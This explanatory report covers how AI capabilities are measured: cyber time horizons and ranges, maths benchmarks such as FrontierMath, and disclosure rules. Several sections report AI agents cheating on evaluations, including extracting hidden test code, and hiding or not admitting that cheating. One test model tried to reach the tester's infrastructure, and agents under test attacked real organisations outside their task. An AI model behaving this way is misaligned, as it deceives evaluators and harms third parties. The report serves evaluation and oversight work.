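Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, cites sceptics who doubted that any of this amounted to a new danger. They argued that GPT-5.5 did about as well on various cyber benchmarks and that its release caused no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating a cyber range result as a forecast of damage. However, it does little to undermine the measurement itself, because AISI tested models without their usual safeguards on networks without defenders, and neither condition holds for most attacks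 with a public model.

### Doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and 80% levels. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the revised rate.

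This trend is based on few models, but when AISI left them out one at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than both trends had predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and two models are too few to decide.

METR's software tasks differ from AISI's tasks, so METR's results provide some independent support. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. However, the two organisations test many of the same models and fit the same kind of curve, so an error in the method could affect both sets of results.

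The estimated speed of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released in the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 5 months to about 3.

AISI uses its short tasks and its ranges to estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, are behind the leading closed ones. AISI reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks, but like Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the ranges. The lag is therefore four months on the short tasks and seven on the ranges, compared with the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. In July AISI also tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI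 Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models, and includes results with 95% intervals on a benchmark for developing attacks from known flaws.

### When models solve the longest tasks

By May 2026, AISI's suite contained almost no tasks that the best models failed. Only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

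Estimating a time horizon requires failures as well as successes. If a model solves every task, the data contain no falling part of the curve, and a larger $h$ always fits at least as well as a smaller one. AISI's fitting method penalizes extreme values, which can keep the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons.

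The token limit allows the series to continue by making the tasks artificially hard. It also changes what the series measures, because a model can now improve its horizon by wasting fewer tokens, without gaining any new ability. AISI accepts this to keep the results comparable.

Repeating the six tasks would not help much. If they were a random sample of all cyber tasks of that length, a model able to do only 80% of such tasks would still solve all six 26% of the time. AISI sensibly calculates its error bars by drawing new random samples of both tasks and runs 1,000 times. The error bars therefore reflect the lack of long tasks, and their upper ends are very high for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

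METR has the same shortage. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so METR could say only that Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was "at least 16 hours". Horizon estimates are imprecise even well below that ceiling. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is 4.7 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than nine months of progress if horizons double every 4.2 months.

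New long tasks are slow to produce because timing one expert on a 40-hour task takes a full working week, and a reliable baseline needs several experts. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. If the horizon doubles every four or five months, adding tasks twice as long as today's hardest ones will extend the scale's useful life by only four or five months.

### How to score a model that cheats

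When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate depended far more on scoring than on sampling error. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. For example, it sometimes submitted unfinished work to learn what the hidden tests were, and in one case extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours. METR (2026) considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, the horizon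 would take about 19 months to grow that much.

The rule for scoring cheating affects an ordinary pass rate. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 trials honestly, fails 36 and cheats in 14. Its pass rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 58% (50 of 86) if the tester discards those trials, and 64% if cheating counts as success. METR's three results were much further apart because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, which determine where the curve falls.

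None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it did not use. For a monitor meant to warn of danger, the cautious approach is to publish the result under each rule, as METR did, and investigate if any result crosses the alert threshold. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that Sol was probably not far above the best existing models.

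AISI checked its own cyber tests for cheating. These tests ask models to break into systems, so the rules have to specify which systems they may attack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. A language model read the full record of each run and marked any attempts to cheat. The share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to The Decoder. These figures are minimums, because the language model misses some attempts. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones.

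People at AISI also read transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating remains in the published counts. Simpler checks would not be enough, because models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked them about it, and many had not mentioned it in their written reasoning. When asked, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI worries that pressure to keep up with fast releases will leave too little time for reading transcripts by hand.

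### Tests that reached real systems

A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible to solve. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's test infrastructure. This did no damage but set off a security alert.

More serious incidents followed in 2026, when agents under test at several organisations acted against real systems. AISI reported its own in August. It had run seven models 122 times on two ranges with internet access, because a human attacker would also have it. In a few runs, agents used that access against real people and organisations outside their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor runs as they happened and reconsidered the design of the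 tests. It resumed most of its testing around October 1. Anthropic reported in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations from July 23.

A containment failure can thus interrupt monitoring just as models are becoming more capable. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra during AISI's pause. AISI published a test of Astra in late September, but it used simulations to see how often the model launched unrequested attacks, so it measured behaviour rather than capability. If the cyber horizon keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it grows by about a third during a two-month pause.

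Safer tests can also produce results that aren't comparable with earlier ones. Without internet access, a model has fewer tools than an attacker would give it, so its score may fall even though its ability has not. Testers can measure this effect by running an older model with and without internet access, but only if they have an online environment that is secure enough.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months building it, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls, and its builders did not deliberately include a route to a successful attack. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026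 to solve it.

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two models had solved Zero Energy. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed; an unrelated technical fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

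These counts leave much less room for chance than those on The Last Ones. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% lower bound on the true completion rate is 78%. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, a split this clean between its results and 12 of 12 would occur by chance less than once in 400 times. The range still gave no early warning. AISI had never used it before, so there was no record of models gradually getting closer to completing it, and AISI published the result almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release began.

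A set-up mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. The completions therefore show that the models can take over such a network from a foothold inside it, but not whether they could have got in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately. It also turned off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons, and no human team defended the network. However, the models had no internet access, and AISI thinks that larger budgets or better tools could improve their results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's description of the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

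Both models have a 100% pass rate on this range, so the pass rate no longer shows which is better, but time and cost still do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A monitor that records the cost of every success can therefore keep tracking progress for a while after its tasks become too easy.

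Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, but he warned that the test did not show they could evade a capable security team. The security company Irregular has tested evasion more directly. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports scores for three categories of single tasks. The model scores 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, it scores 52%, almost unchanged from Sol's 51%. Since April, AISI has been planning a range with active defenders, which would also test evasion.

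## Counting the first solutions to hard mathematics problems

To see a model succeed at something new in mathematics, testers only have to pose a problem, whereas in cybersecurity they must first build a network and contain the model. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred mostly unpublished problems written by mathematicians. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, usually a large whole number or a complicated expression, so guessing almost never works. The hardest group, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems that can take an expert weeks.

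### Three counts of solved problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the tier's 48 private problems, one through the web app and one with Epoch's own harness. The model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same, so it solved eight in at least one run. Together, the models Epoch had tested by then had solved nine.

The count from one run shows how many problems a user can expect the model to solve on the first try. The count over all its runs shows what the model can do at least sometimes, which matters to users who can repeat attempts, and it usually rises sooner when a model gains a new ability. The count over all models gives the date when an AI first succeeded. However, it can never fall, and it also rises when testers simply run more tests. GPT-5 Pro's second run added two problems to its total, although the model had not changed.

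On the easier Tiers 1–3, GPT-5 solved 85 of 290 problems in one run and 134 at least once in 32 runs, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). The second run added 16 problems, while the last 16 runs together added four. Across all recorded runs, at least one model had solved each of 165 problems. Epoch proposed comparing a new model's extra successes with the list of problems already solved. If the extra successes are on that list, models have mainly become more reliable, but successes on other problems point to a new ability.

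### Tier 4 from July 2025 to September 2026

Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best model, o4-mini, scored 6.3% when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025. The table shows how the scores rose.

| System | Solved in one run | Solved by any system up to then |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, July 2025 | 3 of 48 (6%) | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 (13%) | 9 |
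| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 (38%) | 20 |
| Google's AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | 23 of 48 (48%) | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 40 of 41 (97.6%), corrected set | – |

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* shows no sign that this access helped, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of those 28 problems and 11 of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. The cheaper GPT-5.4 solved 18 different problems over ten runs, as many as the Pro version solved in one.

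The 48% in May 2026 came from a system of cooperating agents built on an existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored only 19% by itself (*AI co-mathematician*, 2026). The system had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, whereas Epoch's usual harness stops a model at a fixed number of tokens. It solved three problems that no AI system had solved before and missed two that others had solved. Therefore, at most three of its 14 extra successes over Gemini 3.1 Pro were on problems no AI system had solved before.

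### Errors in 42% of the problems

In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and allowed for errors in 10% in its calculations. On May 11, 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the whole benchmark. The corrected version followed on June 12. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven, which left 43 problems in that tier. Two of these are public and do not count towards the scores.

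Such a repair can raise the score of an unchanged model. Suppose the AI co-mathematician's 23 successes were all on problems that Epoch did not change. Removing seven other problems would raise its score from 48% to 56% (23 of 41). If it had also answered the 12 corrected problems correctly but the faulty key had rejected its answers, its score would be 85% (35 of 41). Under these assumptions, repairs could explain between 8 and 37 of the 50 points between it and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which rounds Astra's score to 98%, is right that the model "saturates" Tier 4, but nobody can calculate the speed of progress from 48% and 98%.

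The remedy is to test older models on the corrected problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that Epoch did this for a selection of models. All their scores rose, and their rankings stayed broadly similar. If a provider has withdrawn an old model, testers can still compare it with newer models on the 31 Tier 4 problems that Epoch left unchanged, provided they kept its results for each problem.

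Correcting a problem or its answer key can also change the date of the first success. Rescoring old logs with a corrected answer key may make that date earlier. If the problem itself was worded incorrectly, earlier failures are not evidence that the model couldn't solve it, and the record has to restart from the correction.

The errors also weaken the evidence for Epoch's 2025 estimate that GPT-5 would solve less than half of the problems in Tiers 1–3 however many times it tried. To check the estimate, Epoch gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems. All of them failed, but a correct answer would also have been marked as a failure if the answer key was wrong.

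### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

With Tier 4 nearly exhausted, Epoch turned to unsolved problems. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the 20th century, posed hundreds of questions, ranging from side remarks to central problems in their fields. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website, which listed 652 as unsolved when Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) appeared on September 1. For the benchmark, Bloom chose 68 whose solutions he thought would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

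In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra would have had three solutions under a slightly higher cost limit. In this run it also settled problem 1, which dates from 1931 and concerns sets of $n$ whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, with $2^{n-1}$ as the largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this, but the disproof cost $405, which was over the limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. The unsuccessful attempts really cost around $550 each. OpenAI had not yet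 published Astra's prices, so the harness used Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high.

They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings. Over all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
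| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, so the average cost per solved problem rose from about $10,000 to $44,000.

If Epoch had published a score of five for Astra and zero for Sol, readers could not have told how much of the gap came from the extra $200,000. At equal budgets, Astra solved two problems and Sol solved none. That is still weak evidence, because if the two models were equally able, both successes would go to the same model about half the time. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence, because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time it tried, never spending more than $271, while the other four models all failed at both.

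However, a monitor that never spent more than $300 on a problem would have missed the other three solutions. A year later, when models had become cheaper, it might have reported them as a new ability. A monitor needs the same budget on every date to measure change. It also needs occasional runs at a much higher budget, reported separately, to show what a well-funded user can already do.

The amount of work that a dollar limit allows can also change. If a provider halves its prices, $300 buys twice as many tokens, and the count may rise even though the model is the same. Dollars are the right unit for measuring what a solution costs, but a token limit keeps the amount of work closer to constant.

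### Why a zero leaves room for success

Sol failed at all 68 problems. If these were 68 independent trials from one pool of similar problems, the 95% upper bound on its pass rate would be about 4%. But this bound applies to the average over the pool, and Sol tried each problem only once. If $p_i$ is its chance of solving problem $i$, it fails at all of them with probability

$$\prod_{i=1}^{68}(1-p_i).$$

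A model with a 50% chance of solving one problem and no chance of solving the rest would score zero half the time. Even a model with a 63% chance of solving each of three problems would score zero in 5% of runs, since $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. Sol could therefore score zero and still be able to solve one or two of these problems more than half the time.

More attempts narrow the range slowly. Astra made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the problems it never solved, between two and five at each. Given these failures, its average pass rate on them is below 2%, but the true rate for a single problem with three failures could still be as high as 63%. Lowering that bound to 2% for each of the 68 problems would take 150 attempts per problem, which would cost about $3 million at $300 an attempt.

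Testers would probably miss some solutions even with that effort. Epoch gives the example of a ten-step proof where the model gets each step right half the time. The model then succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average, and a tester needs 709 attempts for an even chance of seeing at least one success.

### Checking a proof without an answer key

Because nobody knows the answer to an open problem, Epoch accepts only proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The model may prove or disprove the conjecture. A program called Comparator then compiles the proof in isolation from the model's machine, confirms that it proves exactly the stated conjecture without extra assumptions, and replays every step through Lean's core checker.

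Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question Erdős asked. Fifty of the 68 statements come from a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Adamczewski and Bloom illustrate the risk with an earlier project, which ran an agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent settled nine statements from seven problems but unambiguously solved only four of the problems. In one of the others, the word "density" had several possible meanings, and the agent disproved the claim under one, proved it under another and left a third open.

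The choice of unit affects Epoch's own count too. One problem is to find how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. A proof that the answer is 5 would settle all three and could raise a model's score by 4.4 points.

Writing a proof in Lean can also be harder than finding it. OpenAI's solution of another Erdős problem, on points at distance 1 from each other, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model that fails on FrontierMath Erdős may therefore have found a correct argument but run out of money while formalizing it. Human referees avoid this problem, but they would have to repeat their work for every new model. In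 the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, thirty experts judged 39 submissions and could ask for revisions.

### Rediscovered results

A correct proof may not be new. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems whose pages did not mark them as known. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites a project that started from 700 problems listed as open and reported 13 as addressed. Of the 13 solutions, five seemed new and eight were already in the literature. Dividing 13 by 700 does not give a success rate for proofs, because most of the 13 solutions were found in the literature rather than proved, and some of the 700 problems may not have been open.

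When a model finds a published proof, the tester should record a success at searching. Proving a known result independently shows the same ability as proving a new one, but testers can rarely establish that the model never saw the earlier proof in training. An earlier proof may also turn up after a solution has been counted as new, and the count then has to go down. When AI solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, a volunteer who had often found earlier solutions to such problems searched for one and found nothing. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls the result the first recognised case of AI solving an Erdős problem autonomously, but notes that an older solution may still exist.

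Published work can also give models a shortcut on private problems with known answers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint. The solution belongs in the count because the answer was correct and the search was allowed, but it is weak evidence that the model could have done the skipped work.

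The date of a first success also depends on when someone first gives a model the problem. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten major open problems. thezvi notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the older models Sol and Fable later solved one of them in ordinary chats. They may have been able to do so for months, although knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. He also quotes an OpenAI researcher saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. Without the number of failures, outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate. A database that includes failures showed a 1–2% success rate for AI on Erdős problems in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

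### After the proofs are public

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which published over 700 proofs that month. None of the models Epoch had tested by then could have learned these solutions in training, because the latest published cutoff for their training data was in June.

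Later models may have seen the proofs in training, so Epoch can leave out the problems solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes the problems known to be solvable. Without the 17 solved problems, Astra's original score drops from 2 of 68 to 0 of 51, and a stronger model might also score zero on the remaining problems. The excluded problems can still help detect decline. If a new model fails at a problem that Astra solved, even though it may have seen the proof, it is probably weaker at mathematics than Astra.

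## What developers publish and what regulators are told

If testers publish their tasks and answers, models can learn them in training, and pass rates may then rise without any gain in general ability. Some tasks also contain details that could help someone build a weapon. For both reasons, testers often keep the tasks private and publish a count for each category, which outsiders cannot check.

### Keeping the tasks private

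SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests the biological abilities of AI models, gives the developers of those models only overall statistics, so that they can't see which tasks a model failed and train it on those. It also adds canary strings, distinctive sequences of characters, to its tests and checks whether any tasks have leaked. It keeps some tasks, called a holdout set, entirely private and regularly compares results on these with results on the others.

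A model that does much better on ordinary tasks than on equally hard holdout tasks may have seen some of the ordinary ones in training. Suppose it passes 40 of 50 ordinary tasks and 25 of 50 holdout tasks. The gap is 30 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 18 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A 10-point gap on the same number of tasks could easily be due to chance.

Keeping a test secret protects it, but can also hide the tester's mistakes or wish to please a client. SecureBio therefore publishes its own reports where it considers disclosure appropriate, states who paid for the work and doesn't let developers remove unfavourable results. Readers still have to trust SecureBio, but they no longer rely on the developer alone.

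### A minimum useful entry

A monitor can publish enough to make a count interpretable without revealing any task. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Finding and exploiting a flaw in unfamiliar code |
| Model version | Model X, checkpoint of November 3, 2026 |
| Date of run | November 10, 2026 |
| Harness | Version 2.3, with a command line and no internet access |
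| Budget | 10 million tokens per trial |
| Trials | 50, one on each of 50 probes |
| Successes without safeguards | 4, all confirmed by reading transcripts (8%, 95% interval 2–19%) |
| Successes with safeguards | 0, with 41 refusals (95% interval 0–7%) |
| Previous run without safeguards | 0 of 50 in October, same harness and budget |
| Alert rule | Passes on three different probes, a rule fixed before the run. Result: alert |
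| Human comparison | Ten security professionals, five probes each, eight hours per probe: 31 of 50 (62%, 95% interval 47–75%) |

The four confirmed successes show that Model X can do some of these tasks. They are weaker evidence that it has improved since October, because even if nothing had changed, all four successes in the 100 trials would fall in the November run about 6% of the time. With safeguards on, the model had no successes, mostly because it refused 41 times.

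### How much to make public

*STREAM*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, asks for much more. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

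Model X's entry would lose points because it doesn't describe the threat, include a sample task or explain who wrote and reviewed the checker. It also has no "rule-out" threshold, a score below which the developer would conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical multiple-choice test about laboratory work on which untrained people score 60%. A model scoring below that would almost certainly lack expert skill, but a higher score would only justify more tests, because answering the questions is easier than doing the work. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state whether they chose such thresholds before or after seeing the results.

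If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. However, STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a thorough description of a badly designed test can earn full marks.

The companies' own guidance sorts information by who should receive it. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) has three tiers:

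| Tier | Recipients | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, general methods, main results, limitations, a harmless sample task |
| 2 | Trusted researchers, other developers, government agencies | Full threat models, detailed methods, techniques that improve the model's performance |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards, including government agencies where appropriate | Specific weaknesses in a model, private test sets, training data |

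The two schemes differ most over elicitation. To get full marks under STREAM, a developer must describe its prompts, tools and token limits in detail, leaving out only what is sensitive. The forum would share such details only within trusted networks, though it acknowledges that many experts wanted them public. It suggests that developers could publish general information, such as the hours spent improving performance. Readers of a monitor's results also need the token budget and the kinds of tools, because a change in either can change the count. Publishing these would not help an attacker much.

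The forum also allows developers to publish more or less depending on the result. It reports that some experts want more openness when a company claims that a model lacks an ability, since others need to check that claim. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. It makes sense to withhold instructions that an attacker could use. But a developer that ran a monitor this way would publish less as the results became more worrying, so the alert rule needs to be public beforehand.

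### From a score to a conclusion

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully satisfied eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partially satisfied another eight. No report met the other seven. None included a sample question or specified what result would have changed the company's conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, which includes Google and OpenAI, had recommended sample questions in its guidance shortly before the two companies published these reports.

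The three reviewers also helped write STREAM and applied it to reports that predate it, but their examples still show real problems. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and within the plausible margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons understates the experts' ability because they took a harder version of the test.

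The o3 report shows how a test's format can hide progress from anyone monitoring a model. OpenAI used a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on the version it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

Details are often missing outside biology too. In Evaluation Cards, a collection of reported benchmark results, 78% of the results lack at least one detail of the test setup, most often the output length and the sampling settings.

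Another complaint is that companies sometimes test only the model with its safeguards on. A low score is then weak evidence of what an attacker could do after getting around them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing the model both with and without safeguards. The score without safeguards indicates how dangerous the model would be if they failed, and the difference between the two scores indicates how much they help. The comparison can be misleading, because the training that removes refusals may also damage the model. On two chemical and biological tests, one OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them.

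In April 2026, SecureBio had a week to test GPT-5.5 before its release, with the filter for biological content switched off. SecureBio found that the model exceeded all expert human scores on its knowledge tests but had less conclusive results on longer practical tasks, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden.

### Warning governments before the threshold

Even a complete report can come too late. OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, but did not publish its system card, the report on its safety tests, until August 8. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research propose that developers warn governments much earlier.

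Under one proposal, a developer would report precursory capabilities, which are simpler skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. The proposal gives the analogy of a burglar, who can't open a vault without knowing how to work on locks. These skills would form zones leading towards a red line, the level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. For scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, an early zone includes the model's ability to reason about itself, a later one includes lying about its abilities, and the last is cheating on evaluations without anyone noticing.

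Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes that a developer tell a national AI safety institute as soon as its tests find one of these skills. The institute would protect the information more strictly as the model moved closer to the red line, and could eventually classify it. Institutes would also alert each other, provided the recipient could keep the information secure. Reporting confidentially to a neutral body could reduce the risk that news of one company's progress makes its rivals hurry.

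The proposal fits periodic monitoring well because tests of precursors can rule out a more advanced ability. If a model can do $C$ only when it can also do $A$, then

$$P(C) \le P(A).$$

If a model fails all 150 independent attempts at $A$, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 2% for $A$, and therefore for $C$ as well. This holds only if $A$ is necessary for $C$ and the two tests use the same conditions. $A$ may not be necessary for a model even if it is for people, because the model may find another way to do $C$.

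Success at $A$ is much weaker evidence about $C$, since the model may still lack everything else that $C$ requires. Pistillo and Stix's earliest zones also include very general abilities, such as achieving goals. Today's coding agents already do that, so an institute would learn nothing new from an alert for it. The later zones would be more useful, but developers would first have to agree on probes for them.

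### New tests under the European Code

The EU and California have made some of these ideas law, but only some of the resulting duties require developers to retest their models.

| Duty | Does it require new tests? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: lighter evaluations at trigger points | Yes, at points the company chooses | The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2 |
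| EU Code: full assessment before release and after important changes | Yes, but the company may reuse results that are still valid | As above |
| EU Code: updated report every six months | Yes, with the same allowance and three exceptions | As above |
| EU AI Act: alert from the scientific panel | No, but the Commission may investigate afterwards | The panel has had this power since August 2 |
| California: summaries of internal-use risk | No | In force since January 1 |
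| California: state report on incidents | No | First report due from January 1, 2027 |

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Code of Practice is one way to comply with it. Independent experts prepared the Code as a voluntary tool, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to cover between 5 and 15 companies.

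A company that signs the Code agrees to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life. It chooses what triggers them and has to justify those choices in its safety framework. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, wider access for users, more computing power for each answer, or new tools. The tests may be automated and needn't meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. If the results give cause for concern, the company has to look more closely or repeat the full assessment. This resembles the periodic monitoring cycle, but the Code sets no minimum frequency or alert threshold.

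The company must also update its report on a model when it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. More training after release, new tools and more computing power can all give it such a reason. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. This requirement covers changes that tests tied only to a model's first release would miss.

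The Code requires a company to send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The company can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model is considered at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment. A company has to keep testing to know that a model's abilities haven't changed, but the Code doesn't specify what evidence the company needs before skipping an update.

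### What reaches the AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office receives far more information than the public does. The company must send it all relevant test results and explain the tasks, scoring and elicitation. The company must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the model at its full ability, and describe when its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Critics say public reports lack these details. The AI Office must get the report by the time the model goes on sale, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company sends an interim report.

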